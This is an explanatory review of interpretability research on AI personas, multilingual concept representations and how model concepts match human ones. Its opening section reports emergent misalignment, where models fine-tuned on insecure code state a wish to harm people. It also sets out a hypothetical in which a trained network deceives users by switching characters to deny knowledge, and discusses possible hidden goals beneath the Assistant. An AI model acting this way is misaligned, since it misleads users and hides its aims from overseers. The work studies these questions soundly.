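In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose an account of AI assistants that starts from author modelling. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users.

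*The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Characters become more likely if they would have given the answer in the example, and less likely if they wouldn't. The calculation is the same as in the lorry example, with characters in place of nationalities. Suppose the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious, and a malicious character is three times as likely as a decent one to write insecure code. Five independent examples of insecure code would change the odds from 1:99 to 243:99, which raises the chance to 71%.

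Real models behave somewhat like this. After training on insecure code, a model may write that it wants to harm people, although the code never mentions harming anyone. The same training doesn't have this effect if the user's prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it no longer suggests malice. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

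Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues cite a latent in GPT-4o that controls much of the shift towards malice and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotions work as well before post-training as after it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added a persona with chosen values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

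However, this account is hard to refute. When an assistant miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues say that the network is trying to play a human-like character but lacks the ability, like a novelist who gets a fact wrong. That is plausible for spelling, but if every strange behaviour is explained this way, none can be evidence against the account.

### What might lie beneath the character

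Supporters of a rival view think the character is only a mask. They call the network underneath a shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Colin Fraser wrote, "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real" (quoted in Willison 2025). He describes the shoggoth's motivations, if it has any, as strange and almost impossible to understand.

Some people use "shoggoth" in a weaker sense. A commenter on *Why do we assume there is a real shoggoth behind the LLM?* defines it as whatever process achieves a low loss on token prediction. Such a process certainly exists and isn't a character, but it needn't have goals. Marks and colleagues contrast the stronger view with one on which the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. They are unsure which view is closer to the truth.

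One way to compare the two views is to look at what a model writes when it isn't speaking as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose Claude's next task. Heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, Claude favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Before post-training, the same model gave each side about 50%.

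So post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines, and Claude is no longer a pure predictor of text. But both views can explain this. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network writes. Even if the network does have its own preferences, they match the Assistant's and aren't alien.

Better evidence for a shoggoth would be a stable preference that persists whichever character the model plays, differs from the Assistant's preferences, and has no obvious source in the training text. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something close to this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used its choices to estimate how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict those estimates from its activations.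 They then applied the probe while the model played other characters.

An evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's choices. When the researchers added the probe's direction to one task and subtracted it from the other, the characters chose the first task about 95% of the time, averaged over six characters. When the researchers steered the opposite way, the characters chose it about 5% of the time. The direction therefore seems to track how much the current character likes a task, so it has a role but no fixed content, like the context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B.

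Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference that all the characters shared. This counts against a shoggoth with strong tastes, at least in the models and characters they tested. It doesn't rule out one whose preferences matter only in situations the tasks didn't include.

The evidence may also change as developers do more post-training. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that models trained to reason at length outperform older ones because they do something other than simulate a person. Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character, though they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025.

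### Alien goals and alien concepts

Pierucci and colleagues point out that strange goals and strange concepts are different things. A shoggoth that wanted to fill the universe with semicolons would have a strange goal that uses only familiar concepts, while a network with no goals could still use distinctions that no person makes. Even a decisive result about the shoggoth would therefore not settle the completeness claim.

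There is good evidence that language models contain human concepts. Representing malice, politeness and what someone knows or wants helps a model predict what people write, even though that task is different from being a person. Early persona vectors and the shared preference direction suggest that models represent such categories in a form that applies to many characters.

The same evidence can't support the claim that human concepts cover everything a model represents, because a persona vector, like a probe, starts from a category someone has already thought of. If a model sorted writers by an unnamed mixture of rhythm, punctuation and age, nobody would think to ask it for a story about that kind of writer.

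Some of a model's behavior may not come from the psychology of any character it plays. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would deceive users even though neither character lies, so someone who looked only for a dishonest persona would miss it. It would still be easy to describe once someone had found it.

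## Concepts shared across languages

Languages have different words for the same concept, so researchers can test whether a model's features represent words or meanings. A model with features for words would need separate mechanisms for "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese, and it would have to learn the opposite of each word separately. Its languages could share most of these mechanisms if the features represented meanings instead.

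A model could reach the same loss with concepts shared across languages or with a separate copy of each concept for each language. Limited capacity favours sharing, because with separate copies nothing the model learned from English text would help it with Chinese.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, to be completed with the opposite of "small". They traced the features that led to the answer and sorted them into three groups: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (small) and the language of the answer.

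Claude's early layers recognise the words. For example, they combine the several tokens of the French "contraire" into features for opposites that are active in all three languages. In the middle layers, these features and the ones for smallness activate features that favour words for "large". Other features detect the text's language from clues such as the opening quotation mark. Near the end of the network, the language features and the features for "large" together select the word in the right language.

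To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one group of features at a time.

| Group replaced | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Features for heat | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features for another language | An opposite of "small" in the other language |

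The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, but they also produced suitable French and Chinese words. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same features for these steps in all three languages. The account is incomplete, though, because the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, and one important step runs through attention, which their tracing method doesn't capture.

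The features are also only partly shared. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics, with translations into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activated 100 features, 60 of them shared, the overlap would be 60/140, or 43%. They compared this overlap with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, because some features are active on almost any text.

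The overlap was low at the beginning and end of the network and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Sharing may therefore grow with model size, though a comparison of two models can't rule out other causes.

Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless describe English as the default output. The shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional language-specific features.

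### Reading the middle layers

Earlier research had found English in a more surprising place. It used the logit lens, the method that Kargaran and colleagues later applied to code. The lens passes a vector from an intermediate layer through the output matrix, as though the network had stopped there:

p(L) = softmax(U · norm(h(L)))

Here h(L) is the vector after layer L, norm is the usual rescaling and U is the output matrix.

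*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur". The model correctly answered "花". But in the middle layers, the most likely token was "flower", even though the task involved only French and Chinese.

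The same thing happened with many other words. In the largest version of Llama-2, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Most likely language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The lens finds almost nothing in the first half of the network, where its uncertainty is close to the 15 bits or so of a uniform guess among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. English words appeared first even when the model only had to copy a French, German or Russian word, though less strongly. When it copied a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is because they chose Chinese words that are single tokens, while most of the Russian words and many of the others were split into several tokens.

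These results could mean that Llama-2 thinks in English, in the sense that it translates the input into English and its answer back. They could also mean that it uses a shared space of concepts whose nearest output words happen to be English. It is hard to tell the two apart with the lens, which can only express a vector as tokens from the vocabulary.

An example shows how English could appear without any translation. Suppose that a vector for the concept of a flower, with no language attached, gives "flower" a score of 6 and "花" a score of 5. If these were the only tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 73%. Later layers then add a direction for Chinese, which lowers the score for "flower" to 4 and raises the score for "花" to 7, so "花" now has a probability of 95%. "Flower" scored higher at first only because training on mostly English text had placed its output vector closer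 to the concept's vector.

Wendler and colleagues favour this second reading. They measured how much of each intermediate vector points towards the output vectors of tokens. The share stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the model switched to Chinese. Most of the vector in the middle layers must therefore hold something other than a word ready to be written. They conclude that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English. But the part the lens can't decode might hold other things, such as the context and the target language, so this measurement alone doesn't establish that it holds concepts.

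### Separating the concept from the language

A better test is to move vectors between prompts in different languages. This is called activation patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. They copied the vector at the last position into a run where the model was translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The answer depended on the layer they copied:

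| Layer copied | Typical answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon, in Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon, in Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | Book, in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied vector already contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The output language therefore reaches this position before the concept does.

This still leaves open whether the model has one concept of a book or a separate one for each language. Dumas and colleagues therefore took the vectors for the word "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and averaged them. If each vector is the sum of a concept part c and a language part, then

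average = c(book) + [l(German) + l(Dutch) + l(Chinese) + l(Spanish) + l(Russian)] / 5

and the concept survives intact. If each language has its own concept, the average should be a confusing mixture. When the researchers inserted the average into the prompt about the lemon, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when they used the vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same languages brought no such improvement. Several other models also did better with the average, including Aya 23 8B, which its developers had trained to be multilingual. The averages even allowed models to write good definitions of the concepts.

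These experiments are good evidence against a separate concept for each language, at least for simple words, but they don't rule out English as the shared form. If Llama-2 turned all five words into the English word "book" before translating them, the average would work just as well.

### Models with a different main language

If the shared space is just English, models trained on other mixtures of languages should have no shared space, or one that is just another main language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models with different main languages. They borrow the idea of a hub from neuroscience, where it means a proposed brain region that combines information about a concept from different senses. They hypothesize that a language model similarly forms close representations of inputs with similar meanings, whether the inputs are sentences in different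 languages, code or pictures.

When the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2 processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens. So the language that appears in the middle layers depends on the training text, and English has no special role in the transformer architecture itself.

BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, is the most informative case. No language dominated its middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet English sentences and their Chinese translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did. A model can apparently have a shared space without translating everything into a main language. The comparison doesn't show how fine-grained this space is, because unrelated sentences usually differ in topic as well as exact meaning.

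Wu and colleagues also tried to change the tone of Spanish and Chinese text by adding the difference between Llama-3's vectors for "Good" and "Bad". They report that English steering words worked about as well as words in the text's own language, but the effects were small. Steering with English words towards a positive tone raised the average sentiment score of Spanish text from 0.143 to 0.159, an increase smaller than the typical variation between runs, and barely changed the score of Chinese text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the languages share a direction for sentiment.

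Models for Japanese fall between Llama-2 and BLOOM. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start. When the task was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers favoured English, Swallow's favoured a mixture, and LLM-jp's favoured Japanese. In LLM-jp's middle layers, English words were more likely than Japanese ones when it wrote French but less likely when it wrote Chinese, so it doesn't always work through the same language.

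### The case for English

Some researchers still think English is more than the vocabulary nearest to the models' internal representations. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They then used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English, but for only 41% in the more multilingual Aya-23-35B.

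Nouns and verbs were the words most likely to appear in English first. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French words. No English version of "du" or "le" appeared. If the model composed a full English sentence and then translated it, the small words should appear in English too, although "du" has no exact English equivalent.

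Schut and colleagues then steered the models to write about particular topics. Vectors calculated from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the space were universal, all languages should work about equally well. The result counts against a completely neutral space but is compatible with a shared space that represents English best, since a model that has read far more English may produce a cleaner vector from English examples.

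Their other results fit well with the idea of a shared space. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar. When the researchers blended the vector for an English question about Canada's capital with the vector for the same question in Dutch, the model still tended to answer correctly, and only the language of the answer changed.

Newer studies also find both sharing and a preference for English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), models trained on different mixtures of languages represented different languages almost identically until the later layers, where a small set of features helped select the output language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites an earlier finding that shared representations depend little on the mixture of languages in training.

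*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) extends the question to a model that processes audio. Although the clips and prompts were in English, the most likely word in the model's middle layers was English in 53% of cases and Chinese in 39%. During a clip of music, the words for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian all appeared. This looks more like a single concept represented near words from several languages than like a translation into English.

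*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found English to be more prominent, using prompts with English as the source language. When the target was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the total probability of common English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic letters stayed unlikely until layer 24. Patching experiments found changes at the same layers, which makes this result more convincing than evidence from the lens alone. But some of the English may have come from the prompts.

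A different view is that models work mainly in the language of the question. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) calls them "locally monolingual", partly because GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. This evidence is ambiguous, since a translation can lose details, and facts about a country may be easier to retrieve in the language people used to write about them.

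A shared space with a bias towards the main training language best explains the results. It accounts for why Baichuan-2 favours Chinese and BLOOM favours no language, and why swapping the concept in Claude works across languages even though English remains the default output. But most of the experiments used single words or short sentences, and *When Meanings Meet* (2026) warns that shared spaces may behave differently when models translate whole sentences, write open-ended text or reason.

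### Grammar and invented languages

Languages also share grammatical categories, such as singular and plural, that speakers use without naming them. A model could use the same feature for the plural in "cats", "chats" and "gatos", even though the rules for forming the plural differ. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found shared representations of grammatical concepts. It concludes that mechanisms for syntax are organised by language type, so sharing depends on how languages build their sentences.

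We would expect this if models learn to reuse patterns across languages only where doing so improves prediction. A word order rule that works in English and French may help little in Japanese. Models can also carry too much over from one language to another. *Separating Syntax from Language* cites evidence that they tend to favor English-like constructions in other languages. In Spanish, for instance, a model might include a subject pronoun that a native speaker would leave out.

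Invented languages test whether a model can apply a concept without familiar words or grammar. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages with unusual combinations of rules to GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. They gave no examples of correct output. Each model answered 50 times per rule.

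Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Because the rules often went against common patterns in text, Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models must have used the meaning of the instructions. They present this as proof that such abstraction is possible, not as evidence of human-like understanding. Results varied widely between models, and familiar patterns still influenced their answers.

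The results suggest that models can detach concepts from any existing language. They don't show how, since the researchers studied only the models' output. The tasks also depend on human concepts, because people designed the rules and explained them in ordinary language.

### When languages divide the world differently

Most of these experiments favour concepts that translate neatly. Wendler and colleagues selected Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. Zhong and colleagues started from pairs of Chinese and Japanese words with the same meaning. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't study concepts tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods.

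The scoring can hide differences too. German speakers can call a cat "Katze" or, if it is male, "Kater". Dumas and colleagues counted either word as the concept of a cat and added their probabilities together. That was sensible for their purpose, but their score can't show whether the model distinguishes male cats from cats in general.

A model that predicts text well in several languages has to keep many such distinctions in some form. For example, if writers used the Russian words for lighter and darker blue equally often, a model that never learned when to use each would add 1 bit to its prediction loss every time it had to choose between them. To avoid this loss, it might distinguish the shades whenever it reads about something blue, in any language, or it might have a general concept of blue and choose the shade only when it is about to write Russian.

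In the first case, the model would use the Russian distinction between light and dark blue even when reading English. Researchers could test this by training a probe on Russian text to tell the two blues apart, then applying it to English passages about pale skies and navy uniforms. Wendler and colleagues suggest studying the reverse case, where a language uses one word for two concepts, as Russian does with *ruka* for both hand and arm.

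Most existing evidence on such differences is about culture rather than vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues asked models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers leaned towards an answer that fitted the culture of the model's main language, and later layers moved towards the correct one. The question set was small, but the results suggest that a shared space can carry assumptions from one language into another.

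Answers can also differ between languages even when the question is the same. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models' English and Swahili answers to prompts about social topics, and found that the meaning differed in over 55% of pairs. The models may have different social concepts in the two languages, or they may have one set of concepts and express it differently because each language's texts favour different associations. The answers alone are not enough to determine which. Some of the differences may also be mistakes, since Swahili text is much scarcer than English text.

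A feature that isn't tied to one language can still depend on human language. English, French and Chinese all have a word for "small", so a feature for smallness that they share is still a named concept. The shared feature is strong evidence for the containment claim, because the model has captured what the words have in common. Models trained on only one language each also develop partly matching representations, according to *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, so the match doesn't come only from fitting several languages into one network.

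The completeness claim gets no such support because tests that start from translations, just like probes, can detect only what people can already express. A feature can also be shared across languages without concerning meaning. For example, Claude's character count would be just as useful in a French email as in an English one.

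## How closely model concepts match human ones

A language model could have a feature for every concept people use and still relate those concepts in unfamiliar ways. For example, it might treat penguins and robins as equally typical birds, or treat guilt and shame as less similar than people do. If the structure claim is true, such differences should be small. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how people organise concepts by asking them which things are similar, typical or pleasant. Researchers can now ask models the same questions, or compare people's answers with models' internal vectors.

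### Comparing distances

People's judgments and a model's vectors have no common units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing the distances between items. Suppose that people rate how different pasta, noodles and roses are on a scale from 0 to 10:

| People | Pasta | Noodles | Roses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Noodles | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Roses | 8 | 9 | 0 |

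A researcher then measures the distances between a model's vectors for the same words:

| Model | Pasta | Noodles | Roses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Noodles | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Roses | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

RSA correlates the two sets of distances, which here are 1, 8 and 9 for people and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the model. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.99. The rank (Spearman) correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, is 1.

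Two unrelated lists of three distances would have the same order one time in six. Real studies use many more items, and 100 items have 4,950 distances between them, so a close match by luck is unlikely. But a high correlation can still hide large differences. Suppose people's distances for 50 foods and 50 flowers are spread evenly from 1 to 3 within each group and from 7 to 9 between the groups. A model whose distances reflected only whether two words were in the same group would reach a correlation of about 0.98, even though it would place pasta no closer to noodles than to cheese.

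The correlation doesn't explain the distances either. People may put pasta close to noodles because the two look and taste alike, while a model may do so because both words appear in recipes. RSA gives the same result whether or not the reasons match, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the distances for anything.

### Categories and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with three psychology datasets from the 1970s, in which people judged how well items such as "robin" fit categories such as "bird". The datasets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models range from word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, to open language models with up to 72 billion weights, none newer than early 2025. The comparison requires access to a model's internal vectors, so it excludes closed models such as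 GPT-5 and Claude.

The researchers grouped each model's vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of compact clusters, and compared the clusters with the human categories. Their main score, adjusted mutual information, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. They report an average of about 0.45 for the input vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. Word2vec did about as well as the best layers of far larger models. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, reached 0.60.

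Models recover human categories well above chance, and much of this seems to require only simple statistics about which words occur together. How closely the categories match is less certain, because the paper's detailed scores for input vectors never exceed 0.29, far below the stated average of 0.45, and Llama-3.1-70B scores below 0.04 on all three datasets.

To study typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name. If a model's concepts have the same internal structure as people's, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. These are the rank correlations between input vectors and human ratings for some of the models:

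| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (2013) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large (2018) | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On all three datasets, word2vec matched people better than any next-token model did. Most next-token models had correlations below 0.2, both in their input vectors and in the layers that separated the categories best.

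Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding language and generating it may need different kinds of representation. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. A next-token model's input vectors don't have to contain a word's whole meaning, because later layers can add to them, while word2vec has no later layers. Llama's tokenizer also splits the items into about 2.2 tokens each on average, and averaging the input vectors of these fragments may produce a vector that has little to do with the word. The researchers found no correlation between the number of tokens and their results, so tokenization can't explain the whole gap. In later layers, a vector also contains information about position and the coming token, all of which affects a plain similarity score.

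### Whether human categories are inefficient

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, and that people accept some inefficiency in return for richer meaning. They base this on a score for how well a set of categories C represents a set of items X:

L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

Lower is better, and the researchers set β to 1. The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. With N items in total and n in each category,

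I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

where the sum runs over the categories. Eight items in two categories of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. Clusters from every model had a lower L than the human categories.

Distortion depends on squared distances in the model's own vector space, even when the categories are human ones, and k-means chooses its clusters to make those distances small. Suppose a model places a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6 along a line. With two clusters, k-means would group the robin with the bat, which both fly, and the penguin with the seal, which both swim. People might sort the animals into birds and mammals instead.

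| Categories | Bits | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and penguin, bat and seal | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |

The human categories do much worse, but only because the model places the robin far from the penguin. If the researchers had measured distances by how similar people find the animals, the result could have been reversed. K-means would usually beat human categories even on random vectors. The comparison therefore shows that human categories don't follow the model's distances, but it doesn't show that people compress less efficiently or have richer concepts.

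A fairer test would use distances as people perceive them. Zaslavsky and colleagues did this for colour names in 2018 and found that the colour vocabularies of many languages come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Human categories therefore seem efficient, at least for colours. Shani and colleagues cite this work but note that such studies tend to cover a single domain.

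### A closer match in the same model

Llama-3-70B was one of the models with low typicality correlations, at about 0.15 for its input vectors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found that the same model matched people much more closely when they gave it a reverse dictionary task instead of single words. The prompt contains example descriptions, each followed by the word that fits, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the right answer is "moon". With 24 examples, the model gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. To compare the model with people, the researchers used the vector it had computed from the description just before it answered.

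They then compared these vectors with human judgments, mostly about everyday objects from the THINGS database. As a baseline, they used FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

| Test | Llama-3-70B | FastText | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the similarity of word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | not given |
| Choosing the odd one out of three objects (33% by chance) | 52% | 43% | 68% |
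| Finding an object's broad category | 91% | 78% | not given |

The ceiling for the odd-one-out test reflects how often people agree with one another. The vectors also predicted people's ratings on scales such as how fast an animal is. Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The correlation was weakest for ratings of clothes by age.

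These results are strong evidence that Llama-3-70B has information about how people relate objects. But the method helps the model, because the descriptions it receives may already contain part of the answer. A dictionary, for example, usually defines a robin as a kind of bird, while FastText gets only the word. The odd-one-out result shows the limits of the match more clearly. The model stayed well below the human ceiling and did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture.

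Xu, Zhang and colleagues also used the vectors to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions worked in many visual areas, especially those that respond to categories such as faces and places. In the areas that process an image first, vectors fitted to human similarity judgments explained more of the activity than Llama's did. The researchers fitted a linear map from the vectors to the activity at each point in the brain, so the result shows that the vectors contain relevant information, but not that brains and models store it in the same way.

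Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, show how much the measured match between models and people depends on the method. They used three Pythia models from 2023 and 1,000 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They first compared the models' last-layer vectors for the two words in each pair. The highest correlation with the human ratings was 0.25.

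They then looked for neurons whose activity distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences, and measured the similarity of two concepts by the overlap between their sets of neurons. By this measure, the largest Pythia model's similarities had a correlation of 0.79 with people's, close to the 0.84 between people.

The two tests also used different inputs. The researchers identified the neurons using 400 sentences per concept, written by another language model, but took the vectors from single words. Sentences about cats often mention dogs, and this alone could make the neurons for the two concepts overlap. The last layer is also a poor place to look for a word's meaning, because by then the network is preparing its prediction of the next token. Still, the 0.25 alone would have greatly understated how much information about similarity the model contained.

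The neurons also reflect hierarchies. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also belonged to "animal", compared with less than 9% in the control comparisons.

### Senses and movement

People learn what a flower is partly by seeing and smelling flowers, which a model trained on text can't do. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested whether this affects how models rate about 4,442 words. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all released by the end of 2023, the same instructions people received in two earlier surveys. Some questions were about general properties, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Others were about the senses or parts of the body, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it.

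The researchers measured how well each model agreed with individual people and compared that with how well two people agreed with each other. The table counts the properties for which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | General properties (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
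| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The match was also worse for the senses and for movement under RSA, which compared all the properties in each group together. The results on movement may be poor because people seldom write about which muscles they use. Adjusting for the words' concreteness made little difference.

GPT-4 and Gemini had images in their training data, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM didn't. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for the properties most closely related to vision. The strength of a property's relation to vision explained about 70% of the variation in this advantage, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. Training on images is a plausible cause, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training text and post-training, and the companies haven't published enough detail to separate the effects of these differences.

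### Abstract words

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found that whether text-trained models do best with abstract concepts, such as justice, which nobody can see or touch, depends on the question. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all from early 2026.

In one experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four groups: sensations and movements, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each noun, the researchers compared the share of the model's answers in each group with the share of people's answers. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. All the models gave more verbal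 associations and fewer inner states than people did.

The ceiling of 0.97 is demanding because averaging over a group removes most of the differences between its members. If each group had 50 people, the standard reliability formulas imply a correlation of about 0.62 between one person's answers and the group's average, which is still well above 0.37. The original participants also worked in German and the models in English, which may have lowered the score. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result (0.33 for the best models, against a ceiling of 0.91). Human coders who checked the sorting for three of the models got almost the same correlations.

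The same models matched people much more closely when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns for properties such as emotion, colour and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against a ceiling of 0.89. The models evidently have much of the information about how abstract words relate to feelings and senses, but don't use it as people do when asked to list whatever comes to mind.

The researchers also found SAE latents in two Gemma 3 models whose activity tracked human ratings. For most properties, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. These are the best matches from a large pool of candidates, so some of the agreement may be due to chance. Strengthening a latent for social content raised the share of social properties in one model's lists by 14.7 percentage points, which suggests that the latent affects such answers. However, it was also active on some words with little connection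 to social life.

An assistant may list dictionary-like associations because post-training has taught it to explain words helpfully. People in a psychology experiment have no reason to do so. The listing test may therefore measure how a model interprets the request as well as how it organises concepts.

### Emotions

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, since revised to include models from 2026) examines how people and models judge situations that evoke an emotion. It uses 270 short scenarios for 15 emotions. Each scenario asks the reader to imagine a recent event and names the emotion they felt. Seventy-two people in the United States and eight models rated the events on 17 scales, such as how pleasant each event was and how much effort it took.

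People and models arranged the emotions in broadly similar ways, but the models separated them more sharply. Compared with people, they gave more similar ratings to different events for the same emotion and less similar ratings to events for different emotions. A simple classifier that predicted a scenario's emotion from its 17 ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' ratings (1 is perfect), but only 0.26 on people's. The models also agreed with each other more than random groups of people did.

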